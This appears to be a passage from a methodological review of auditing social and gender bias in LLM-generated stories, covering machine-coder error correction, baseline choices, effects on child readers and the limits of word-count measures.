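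The correction can do harm if groups with different error rates share it. In the example with the false gap of 5 points, a researcher who applied the average sensitivity of 85% to both groups would widen the gap to 7.1 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more serious case, in which models graded exam answers. The graders were much better at judging one model's biology answers than another's, and a correction shared between the two models could make the more accurate model look clearly worse. Groups of characters raise the same concern, so each needs its own human-coded sample.

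### A validation routine and what it costs

The check starts with human coders who don't know which condition a story came from. For the bedtime stories, that means hiding the prompt, since a reader who knows a story was for a son may expect a brave hero. Muthukumarana and colleagues call the stories A and B in their rating scale but do not say whether the readers knew which child each was for. Sedaghat Payam recoded 400 of the stories from Russell and colleagues with the prompt, model and original codes hidden. But one person did the coding, starting from labels an AI system had suggested, so errors that machine coders share could have survived. Human coders should give their own answers before they see a machine's.

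Blinding has limits because a story usually reveals its hero's gender and age. When the coder is a machine, auditors can get around this by changing only the hero's identity, much as Jaipersaud and colleagues did, and having the machine code both versions. If the answer to "Who solves the problem?" changes when a grandmother becomes a grandfather, the coder is treating the groups differently. This test needs no human labels, so auditors can run it on thousands of stories, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

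The human sample should cover each group and each measure, because a method that works on one measure may not work on another. In the daughter and son study, an auditor who checked only communion would have concluded that word counts work well. At least two people should code each story so that one person's mistakes aren't treated as the truth. Human labels may also be less reliable for some groups. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, readers agreed more about the female-gendered pairs than the male-gendered ones.

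Several machine coders are useful too, preferably from different companies. If three coders are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote like the one in *StereoTales* is right 94% of the time. Models with similar training probably share many errors, so the real gain will be smaller. Wide disagreement, as between GPT-4o and Gemini on Schwartz's values, suggests that the question needs clearer instructions or a human answer. Running one model repeatedly reveals much less, because it can make the same mistake every time.

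Finally, auditors should report estimates that account for the coder's errors. Besides the formula above, they can use PPI++, which Fiedler found more dependable in simulations. It starts with the estimate from the human codes and adjusts it using the machine's. Suppose people find that 44% of older heroes in their sample solve the problem. The machine's figure is 46% for that sample but 48% for the full set of stories, which suggests that the sample by chance has slightly too few successful heroes. PPI++ adds part of the 2-point difference to the human figure. With a coder that has 85% sensitivity and specificity, it would add about 1.4 points, for an estimate of 45.4%.

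The table shows how many human-coded stories per group an auditor would need to detect the gap between 57% and 46%, again with 80% power. These numbers hold if the stories are independent, the two groups are sampled separately, and the machine has coded so many stories that only the human sample adds uncertainty.

| Method | Coder with 85% on both rates | Coder with 95% on both rates |
|---|---|---|
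| Human coding alone | 320 | 320 |
| Correction formula | 340 | 75 |
| PPI++ | 165 | 60 |

With the weaker coder, the simple correction takes slightly more human work than using no machine coding, while PPI++ halves the work. With the better coder, either method saves most of it. Machine coding is therefore most useful when the coder is very good, or when an audit covers many models and topics whose error rates are similar enough to share a human sample.

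People can check a sample of bedtime stories in a manageable amount of time. If reading and coding one takes three minutes, three people could each code 165 stories per group in about 50 hours combined. Having them read all 62,873 stories would take about 9,400 hours. Longer fiction takes much more time to check. A story of 4,753 words, the average in the study by Russell and colleagues, takes perhaps 20 minutes to read, so the same sample would take about 330 hours. The machine coder in that study cost less than three cents per story.

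Checking every group this way is impractical in a very broad audit. *StereoTales* covers 79 attribute values in ten languages, so even 60 human-coded stories for each value in each language would add up to 47,400 stories. Researchers could instead search all the stories by machine and have people check only the associations they plan to report as findings. The check should use newly generated stories, because an association that stood out among thousands of candidates will usually look weaker in a second sample, even if the coder makes no mistakes.

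## What should generated stories be compared with?

Suppose an audit finds that 70% of the engineers in a model's stories are men. Whether that is a skew depends on the baseline, so the table compares the result with four baselines. The figure for American engineers comes from labour statistics, and the figures for novels and office workers are invented.

| Baseline | Men | Verdict on 70% |
|---|---|---|
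| Equal treatment | 50% | Too many men |
| American engineers | 85% | Too few men |
| Engineers in a collection of novels | 90% | Less male than human fiction |
| Office workers written by the same model | 70% | Nothing special about engineers |

### Equal treatment and population statistics

An even split is a simple standard for women and men, but for ethnic groups it depends on how the researcher defines the categories. Dimgba and colleagues aimed for a quarter of characters from each of four broad groups. With five groups, the target would have been a fifth, and the same stories would have scored differently.

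Equal treatment covers roles and descriptions as well as numbers. With matched prompts, such as the requests for daughters' and sons' stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues used, the baseline is no difference between the two sets of stories.

Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared models with the real workforce in *Generating the Modal Worker*. They had four models write over 1.5 million short profiles of workers in 41 occupations. Women make up 15% of American engineers but 78% of the engineers in Gemini 2.5's profiles. The invented model, with 30% women, already has twice the real share. The researchers treat labour statistics as a description and not an ideal, because copying an unequal workforce can make the inequality seem natural.

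Official statistics can also categorize people differently from the models. The share of White workers was about 31 percentage points lower in the profiles than in the official figures. Some of that gap is probably because the official figures can count one person as both White and Hispanic, whereas the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their workers.

A model can also come close to the real average without any of the real variety. If it made every engineer a man, it would be 15 percentage points from the workforce figure, much closer than an even split would be, but its stories would include no female engineers. The models in the study often did this. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender.

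### Human fiction

Comparing a model with human authors shows whether a pattern is unique to machines, but the result depends on which authors are chosen. A model would look more progressive when compared with novels from the 1950s than with novels from 1990, because the agency gap that Stuhler measured was wider in the earlier novels.

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, compared a model with amateurs. They took about 97,000 story ideas from a Reddit forum, along with the 272,600 stories that people had written in response, and had gpt-3.5-turbo write 206,226 stories from the same ideas. Their software treated the most frequently mentioned character as the hero, inferred words that describe that character and scored them using word lists. These are the average scores for heroes called "he" or "she", in standard deviations from the average of all the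 stories:

| | Men, human authors | Women, human authors | Men, GPT-3.5 | Women, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.43 | −0.38 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Active | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.24 | −0.37 |
| In control | −0.47 | −0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Linked to appearance | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.33 | −0.13 |

Human authors and GPT-3.5 both described women as more positive, less active, less in control and more closely linked to their looks than men. The gaps between men and women were slightly wider in the model's stories, but small compared with the differences between the model and the human authors. GPT-3.5's women were even more in control than the human authors' men. An auditor would therefore call these heroines powerful if the baseline were human fiction, but slightly weak if it were the model's own heroes. The researchers did not check the scores against readers' judgements of whole stories.

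*Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) used a plot with a strong tradition, the Pygmalion myth, in which a man falls in love with a woman he has made. In 2019, 250 American crowdworkers continued a short version of the myth that did not specify the characters' genders. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 40 continuations.

GPT-4's characters were less conventional than those in stories written by people. It made the creator a woman in 21 of its 40 stories, compared with 10% of the human ones, and a quarter featured a same-sex couple, compared with 7.3%. But its storytelling was more conventional than people's. The models' plots, especially GPT-3.5's, were nearly interchangeable, and most ended with a moral such as "love knows no boundaries". The sample is small, and one of GPT-4's stories continued the previous one, so the 40 were not fully independent.

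Newer comparisons add evidence about how stories are told. Russell and colleagues measured moralising, and *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) reports that characters in stories by models from four families are more stylised than those in human-written stories and more likely to change during the story. The models also tend to resolve open plot threads. For questions like these, we can use human fiction to see how much variety is possible without assuming that it is fair.

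### The same model under another prompt

Comparing a model's responses to different prompts helps to isolate the cause of a pattern. If 70% of the engineers in a model's stories are men, but so are 70% of the office workers, the model isn't making engineers male more often than office workers. But this comparison can't reveal a skew that both prompts share.

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, sent OpenAI's models the same requests under different names. They had a model judge whether each pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype. Since answers also vary by chance, they subtracted the pairs that reversed the stereotype. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% across random requests. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story had the highest rates, above 2% for GPT-3.5 and below 1% for the other models.

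Small changes in wording can alter the result. In one example, a user asked for "5" projects for "ECE", which can refer to education or engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects differed between a man's name and a woman's, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) examines the related problem of how measured gender bias changes when a prompt makes the test more or less obvious.

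### Too many women, or no gender at all

Some models now differ from the workforce in the opposite direction to the old stereotype. *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (Spillner, 2024) examined stories by GPT-3.5 about a day in the life of people in 66 occupations. People associate half of these occupations with men and half with women, but 66% of the main characters were women.

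The excess varied by occupation. Women made up 97% of the doctors and most of the lawyers and astronauts, while butchers and carpenters stayed male. Nearly all the occupations associated with women had no male characters. Spillner suggests that human feedback during training may have overcorrected for well-known stereotypes, but the stories in the training data could also be the cause.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with ten newer models and 106 occupations. In most models, women made up between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters. Yet in all ten, the ranking of occupations from most female to most male was closer to people's beliefs about jobs than to the actual workforce. A model can therefore write a higher share of women than in any baseline and still make a nurse more likely to be a woman than an engineer is. The survey of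 beliefs dates from 2003 and the labour data from 2023, so some of the difference between the two baselines may be due to the twenty-year gap.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, looked for the stage of training at which the shift happens. They used four versions of a small OLMo 3 model, saved at successive stages, to generate text about workers whose gender the prompt did not mention. The first version had only been trained to predict text. The odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in that version after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred answers and 3.14 times as high after the final stage.

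If 30% of the engineers in the first version's stories were women, those ratios would raise the share to about 50%, 54% and 57%. But if 1% of the carpenters were women, the last ratio would raise their share to only 3%. The same ratio in every occupation can therefore make most engineers women while leaving almost all carpenters men.

The increase over the first version is clear, although the estimates for the three later stages overlap. As in the study by Li and colleagues, the change in request format may account for some of the increase. The example answers do not explain it, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly linked these occupations with men.

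Models can also avoid the choice. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) gave six models a line in which a talking animal says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. The models continued it in up to three sentences, producing 23,800 stories. The baseline was 1,327 continuations that people had written for an earlier survey.

| | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
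|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

"No gender" means that the story called the animal "it" or repeated a name such as "the pig". Only two stories used "they" for a single animal. The animals in people's stories all went to the river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories. In those, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female. The models therefore wrote fewer male animals than people did, and far fewer female ones.

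Finkley and colleagues argue that gender neutrality can contribute to the erasure of female characters, and recommend training models to spread genders more evenly. Their data clearly show a lack of female animals, but they don't show that neutrality causes it. OLMo 3 left animals' gender unspecified most often, but when it specified one, the share of females was close to the human share. GPT-5.1 left gender unspecified least often and almost never made an animal female.

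A rabbit called "it" can't confirm a stereotype about boys or girls. But gender neutrality is also a default, and it doesn't correct the imbalance in stories that do assign a gender. Its value also depends on whether readers picture the rabbit as male anyway, which the study did not test.

### When is a difference a fault?

Suppose a chatbot that knows its users' names writes about a heroine for Emily and a hero for John. Eloundou and colleagues mention stories whose protagonist matches the user's gender as a difference their method could detect. They say that personalisation may give users more of what they want on average, but that a name is an unreliable guide to who someone is.

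An unbalanced cast can also be defended as realistic. A story set in an engineering office in 1950 may need a mostly male staff. Van der Linden and colleagues recall that Google's image generator once drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Defenders of creative freedom can add that nobody expects a novelist to balance the cast of every book.

Critics are more concerned with what readers see over many stories. A model's default reaches everyone who leaves the detail open, unlike a novelist's habits, which affect only that novelist's books. Switching to another model may not help, because three of the four models that van der Linden and colleagues tested had similar defaults. And if every child gets a hero of their own gender, a boy like John may never read about a girl who builds bridges.

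The arguments for realism and creative freedom are strong for individual stories and for requests that specify a setting. They are much weaker as a defence of a model's defaults, since a request for "a story about an engineer" doesn't require the engineer to be a man. Personalisation is easiest to defend when the user has asked for it.

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the motivations were often vague. They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, which could make this dispute more precise.

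The right baseline depends partly on what the auditor is worried about. If the worry is that stories about engineers will make girls decide engineering is not for them, matching a mostly male workforce doesn't address it, and an even split is a more sensible target. If the worry is that fiction ignores the women who already work as engineers, the workforce is the right comparison, and making 30% of the fictional engineers women is more than enough. If the worry is that Emily might get a worse story than John, the auditor has to compare the same request under both names. If the worry is that stories are becoming monotonous, human fiction is the natural baseline.

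### Evidence of effects on readers

Claims about how stories affect girls' ambitions also need evidence that stories change what readers think. The ratings in *StereoTales* show which associations people consider harmful, but not whether reading stories that contain them does harm.

Block, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) studied 336 children aged 6 to 11 in *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes*. Each child heard two short stories written for the experiment. In one version the boys loved maths and the girls loved reading, in another the roles were reversed, and in a third the characters played sports. The researchers then measured how much faster the children sorted words and pictures when maths shared a button with boys than when it shared one with girls.

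A score of zero means no association between maths and either gender. The average score was 0.20 after the stereotyped stories, 0.10 after the sports stories and 0.02 after the reversed ones. The stereotyped and reversed groups differed by about half a standard deviation. There is weaker evidence that the stereotyped stories raised scores compared with the sports stories, because the researchers tested the sports group some months later and did not assign children to it at random. The stories had no significant effect on how strongly children linked maths with themselves, and nobody knows how long the change in stereotypes lasted.

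Experiments with generated images also found effects on viewers' biases. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants who saw six images from the generator SDXL gave more biased answers to three of four questions than people who saw none. Images from a more inclusive version reduced bias on all four. It made no difference whether the label credited the images to AI or to an artist.

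Neither experiment used generated stories, and Finkley and colleagues leave the effects of such stories on readers to future work. The children also heard completely one-sided stories, whereas a model that makes 70% of its engineers men still writes many women. If the effect were proportional to the share of stereotyped characters, the difference between a 70% mix and an even one would be a fifth of the difference between the stereotyped and reversed stories, or about 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that with the usual 80% power would take about 1,600 children per group. A year of bedtime stories could have a larger effect than two short ones, but testing that would mean following the children for a year.

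## What do these audits miss?

An audit reduces each story to counts and labels, losing information that even a sensible baseline and careful human checks cannot restore. This matters most when a story describes something disapprovingly.

### Depiction is not endorsement

A story that condemns bullying has to show bullying, so a count of cruel acts would group it with a story that treats bullying as a joke, although the two carry opposite values. Software makes the same mistake with simpler texts. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes using words from mentioning them, as when someone quotes a hateful claim to refute it. A filter that doesn't make this distinction may flag the refutation as hate speech.

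Irony is harder to detect because the writer means something close to the opposite of what they say, and no quotation marks signal it. Early programs searched for telltale words or counted positive and negative ones, and *CAF-I* (2025), a paper on irony detection, calls the results inadequate.

An unreliable narrator can keep up an irony for a whole story. The critic Wayne Booth defined the term in 1961, and Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, quote his definition: a reliable narrator speaks or acts "in accordance with the norms of the work", and an unreliable one does not. Such a narrator isn't lying. He is mistaken, often about himself, as in this invented passage:

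> I am a patient man. I chose Clara's friends, managed her wages and corrected her letters, and I won every argument we had. She was weak and foolish and never once thanked me. One Sunday in March she put on her coat and caught the early train. I am confident she will be home for supper, as I have been confident every evening since.

Suppose a word list gives +1 for "chose", "managed", "won" and "confident", and −1 for "weak" and "foolish".

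| | Words on the list | Agency score |
|---|---|---|
| The husband | chose, managed, won, confident, confident | +5 |
| Clara | weak, foolish | −2 |

Most readers would see a capable woman and a feeble man in this story, but this count gives the opposite result. Clara has made the only decision that changes anything, by leaving, and her husband still hasn't understood. The passage lists his acts of control to make them look ridiculous, but the count includes them as strengths.

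The table already assigns every word to the right character, so better coreference resolution would not help, but it does not show whose opinion the words express. "Weak" and "foolish" are the husband's judgements, and the story gives us reasons to reject them.

Narratologists use the term focalization for whose perceptions, thoughts and feelings shape the telling of a story. It is separate from grammatical point of view. "Clara, foolish as ever, had forgotten to say when she would be back" is in the third person but gives the husband's view. An auditor who codes focalization can treat such judgements as the character's own. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) offers a simple version, in which language models rate from 1 to 5 how central one character's or narrator's perspective is to a text.

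*Says Who?* (Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) found that trained readers often disagree about focalization in short literary excerpts. GPT-4o did about as well as the readers, with an average F1 score of 85%. *FocalLens* (2026) tested GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on *The Yellow Wallpaper* and *Persuasion*. The models were nearly perfect on point of view but weaker on focalization, especially when the narration stayed outside every character's mind.

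Unreliable narrators have proved much harder. Brei and colleagues had people with training in English literature label 817 short first-person texts, from fiction to hotel reviews, for three signs of unreliability. These were the best results that any of six language models achieved:

| Sign | Possible answers | Best average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics, such as "it's hard to remember" | 2 | 64% |
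| A conflicting account, or an unreliable past self who hasn't changed | 3 | 36% |
| Resemblance to a stock type, such as the naïf or the madman | 5 | 31% |

Clara's husband has few verbal tics, and nobody contradicts him aloud, so probably only the last sign would expose him. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones may do better, but an auditor would need to test that.

A more direct remedy is to ask separately whether each act happens and whether the story approves of it. Asking for the story's moral, as Wu and Piper do, also gives evidence of approval. In *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (2022), models of the time struggled to pick the right moral from pairs, some of which had opposite values. Auditors could use the same test to check a current machine coder with little effort.

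### Who has an inner life

Two characters can act equally often while only one of them seems like a person:

> Ines held the ladder, passed up the nails and swept the yard. Paulo climbed the ladder, fixed the gutter and wondered whether his father would have been proud.

Each character is the subject of three verbs, but only Paulo has a past and a wish. In 1927 the novelist E. M. Forster called characters "flat" if they were built around a single idea or quality and "round" if they were complex and could surprise the reader. Critics still disagree about how to separate the two, so *CASPER in the Machine* (July 2026) uses eight narrower contrasts from the critic Baruch Hochman. The last column shows how well the paper's classifier, Llama 3.3 70B, matched human labels on 100 stories.

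| Pair | What it asks about the main character | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised or natural | Exaggerated or idealised, or lifelike? | 68% |
| Coherent or incoherent | Do actions, speech and thoughts fit together? | 63% |
| Whole or fragmentary | Is there enough detail for a complete personality? | 57% |
| Literal or symbolic | Only a person, or also a symbol of an idea? | 61% |
| Complex or simple | Several conflicting traits, or one or two? | 62% |
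| Transparent or opaque | Does the reader know their thoughts and motives? | 60% |
| Dynamic or static | Do they change during the story? | 84% |
| Closed or open | Does the ending settle their story? | 75% |

The researchers collected 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum and had a model write a prompt to match each one. Eight models from the GPT, Llama, Phi and Mistral families wrote 4,400 stories from these prompts. When the researchers reduced each set of stories to its most common labels, the typical characters differed on only one pair of labels. Most human-written stories left questions about the main character open, while most generated stories settled them. Nearly all main characters in both sets were coherent, whole and transparent.

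Larger and smaller models wrote a similar mix of characters, except that the smaller models wrote about 10% more stylised characters. Stories varied when a prompt was repeated, and only 3% of prompts got the same closure label every time. Some of that variety probably comes from the classifier, which disagreed with the human labels for closure 22% of the time. Even if three stories all ended the same way, a classifier with that error rate would give them matching labels only about half the time.

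The study covers only main characters, so it cannot show whether Ines is flatter than Paulo. That matters because many of the group differences in earlier audits concerned patients, trainees and clients. Auditors could measure wholeness and transparency for every named character and compare the groups. They would need a better classifier, though, because these are two of the three pairs on which the study's classifier did worst.

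Stories can also treat characters differently by giving different reasons for the same behavior. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) describes generated picture stories in which someone fails to help at an event. A truck driver struggles or seems incompetent, while an optometrist is too busy with work. An audit that recorded only who failed would score the two equally. These are single examples, but a coder could look for the pattern across many stories by noting what excuse, if any, each one gives.

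### Other languages and weaker models

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) audited bedtime stories in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. In each prompt, a parent states a nationality, religion and social class and asks for a story of 300 to 500 words for a six-year-old girl, boy or child. The prompts cover every combination of 27 nationalities, six religious options, two classes, three descriptions of the parent and three of the child, which makes 2,916 prompts per language. Three small models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B) answered each prompt five times, producing 349,920 stories.

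A larger model, Qwen3 14B, listed adjectives for each hero, along with settings and cultural references. Two people checked 100 stories per language, using translation tools when needed, and found that the text at least partly supported 85.6% of the listed items.

For groups of adjectives such as those for agency or intellect, the researchers calculated the logarithm of the ratio between their frequency in boys' and girls' stories. To compare all the adjectives at once, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

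JSD = ½ Σ P_m ln(P_m / M) + ½ Σ P_f ln(P_f / M)

P_m and P_f are an adjective's shares in the boys' and girls' stories, M is the average of the two, and each sum runs over all adjectives. If "brave" makes up 75% of the adjectives for boys and "kind" 25%, and the shares are reversed for girls, the log ratio for "brave" is ln 3, or 1.10, and the divergence is 0.13. Identical descriptions would give a divergence of 0, and descriptions with no adjectives in common would give 0.69. The divergence doesn't show which way the descriptions differ, but it can reveal differences that the chosen groups of adjectives leave out.

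Both 8B models used more words for warmth and connection in girls' stories in every language. In boys' stories, Qwen used more words for intellect, particularly in Arabic and Russian, while Llama used more words for agency, particularly in Japanese and Spanish. Llama's adjectives differed more between boys and girls in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in the four languages without it. Qwen's adjectives did not show this pattern, so grammatical gender alone cannot explain it.

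The researchers also compared each model's pattern of log ratios across languages. Qwen's patterns were similar in most pairs of languages, but Llama's English pattern had little in common with those in several other languages and was sometimes closer to their reverse. An English audit would therefore have predicted Qwen's patterns in other languages fairly well, but Llama's poorly.

Ouyang and colleagues warn that the 1B model's results do not show that it was fair, although it seemed fairest, with log ratios close to zero for every group of adjectives. The model had a poorer vocabulary and relied on stock phrases such as "family values", so it had fewer ways to describe girls and boys differently. A model that calls every child brave and kind would pass this test even if all the girls in its stories stayed at home. Similarly, the smallest model that Masoudian and colleagues tested wrote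 the worst stories and came closest to an even balance when the prompt named no trait.

Other results from the 1B model support the warning. It still linked working-class families with labour and Chinese families with industriousness, so it had enough vocabulary to express some stereotypes. A poor vocabulary therefore may not fully explain the missing gender gap. The model's adjectives also differed more between boys and girls in Russian and Swahili than in other languages.

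The Swahili result is less certain, because only 59% of the 1B model's Swahili stories were in Swahili, and only 31% of Llama 8B's were. With fewer usable stories, more adjectives appear only in the "girl" stories or only in the "boy" stories by chance, which raises the divergence. That can't explain the Russian result, since 96.5% of those stories were usable. Auditors can estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the "girl" and "boy" labels and measuring the divergence again.

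Auditors can also test whether a measure can detect a difference at all. Before reporting that a model treats girls and boys alike, an auditor could ask the model for stories about bold children and timid ones. If the measure shows no difference between those stories, then finding no difference between girls and boys isn't evidence that the model treats them alike.

### Short texts from a single request

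Many audits request very short stories. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, asks for 200 words, though Russell and colleagues collected much longer stories. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) found 275,635 requests for stories in English in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models whose users agreed to publication. The median reply was 450 words long, so short texts are a reasonable match for what users receive in one turn.

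Users' requests look very different from an auditor's. The median request had 114 words, and many users kept revising theirs. One family of related requests had 1,811 versions, though the median family had three. In 94% of cases, the revised request was in a different chat from the version it built on, so a study of single conversations would miss most of the revisions.

Someone who writes a hundred-word prompt has probably already chosen the hero. The model's defaults then matter more for the neighbours, the obstacles and the ending, and an audit that records only the hero reveals little about these. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that, in an earlier release of the same collection, 49% of the chats involving fiction were fanfiction, where the hero usually comes from an existing book, film or game.

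WildChat's users are not typical, however. Fiction appeared in 34% of the 573,453 English chats that Gupta and colleagues studied, but in 7.1% when they counted one chat per user. About 2% of the users with fiction chats produced more than 80% of those chats. In the later and larger collection, 43.5% of the story requests were explicit. A parent who wants a bedtime story may well write one short request, much as auditors do.

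Auditors could still use real requests as a starting point. Deshmukh and colleagues built a program that revises a prompt in the ways users do, for example by changing the plot or adding a character's backstory. Measured by how much they changed the prompt and the resulting story, the program's revisions were closer to users' own (an average distance of 0.15) than those of a model asked only for small, varied edits (0.28). An auditor could check whether a pattern persists across such revisions. Users rarely swap a character's gender, which is the usual change in matched prompts. Such swaps account for at most 384 of about 166,000 edits, compared with 67,000 edits to the plot.

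When people and models take turns writing a story, the people seem to steer it. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, Fundal and Bizzoni (2026) analysed 87 stories, each by one person and one of four models, with ten short turns apiece. They used another language model to measure how unexpected each turn was, given the story so far. People's turns were more unexpected, while the models mostly elaborated on what people had introduced. The models also followed the mood of people's turns more closely than people followed the mood of theirs (correlations of 0.23 and 0.09), and the models' tone was more positive by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

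If this holds more widely, the plots a model uses most often may matter less in co-written fiction than in stories it writes alone, while its cheerfulness may persist. The measure of surprise could exaggerate the difference, though, because a language model may predict another model's prose more easily than a person's. The finished stories were also only about 550 words long, so they are weak evidence of how people write a book with a model.

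There is even less evidence on book-length text. The longest stories in the audits described so far are the science-fiction stories of about 8,000 words that Nonaka and Perry collected, perhaps a tenth of a novel. A novel's heroine could start out making every decision and end up waiting for rescue, and an average over the book would hide the change. Coding each chapter separately would reveal it, and would also suit machine coders, which *FocalLens* suggests are less consistent on longer texts.

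### Categories chosen in advance

An audit that counts only "he" and "she" misses non-binary characters and characters without a gender, such as most of the animals in the stories that Finkley and colleagues collected. Inferring race from first names hides groups without distinctive names, as happened with Native Americans in the audit by Shieh and colleagues.

Coding one attribute at a time can also hide combinations. In this invented example, the figures are the share of heroes whom the story calls obedient:

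| | Girls | Boys | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-class | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Wealthy | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| All | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An audit of gender alone would find no difference, and neither would an audit of class alone, even though working-class girls in the stories are obedient twice as often as wealthy girls.

Ouyang and colleagues generated stories for every combination of their attributes but mostly analysed the attributes singly or in selected pairs. Five stories per combination from each model in each language were too few to say much about any one of the 2,916 combinations. Masoudian and colleagues faced a similar problem when they put six items in a prompt. A list of 28 items allows 376,740 sets of six, far more than their 83,000 stories could cover. A more practical approach is to choose a few combinations in advance and generate several hundred stories for each.

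Wu and Piper caution that fixed lists of values, such as Schwartz's, may not cover all the lessons that readers draw from stories. A reader might learn from Clara's husband that tyrants think of themselves as patient, a lesson that doesn't fit neatly under any of Schwartz's ten values.

Open-ended discovery avoids some of these gaps by drawing its categories from the stories, so nobody has to suspect a pattern beforehand to find it. By letting its extractor list any adjective, *BIASEDTALES-ML* found that Llama 8B used "obedient" and "diligent" more in stories for Muslim families, while its stories for Christian families had more affectionate and playful descriptions.

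Testing thousands of extracted words produces more false alarms, because some differences will appear by chance. Retesting on new stories removes most of these false alarms. Of 250, only about six would again show a significant difference in the same direction at the 5% level.

Generating more stories does not remove the extractor's systematic errors. About 14% of the extracted descriptions in the human check had no support in the text. If the extractor associates Muslim children with obedience, it may add "obedient" to its descriptions of many stories, and the audit will attribute that pattern to the model that wrote them. Changing only the family's religion in a finished story and running the extractor again would expose this error.
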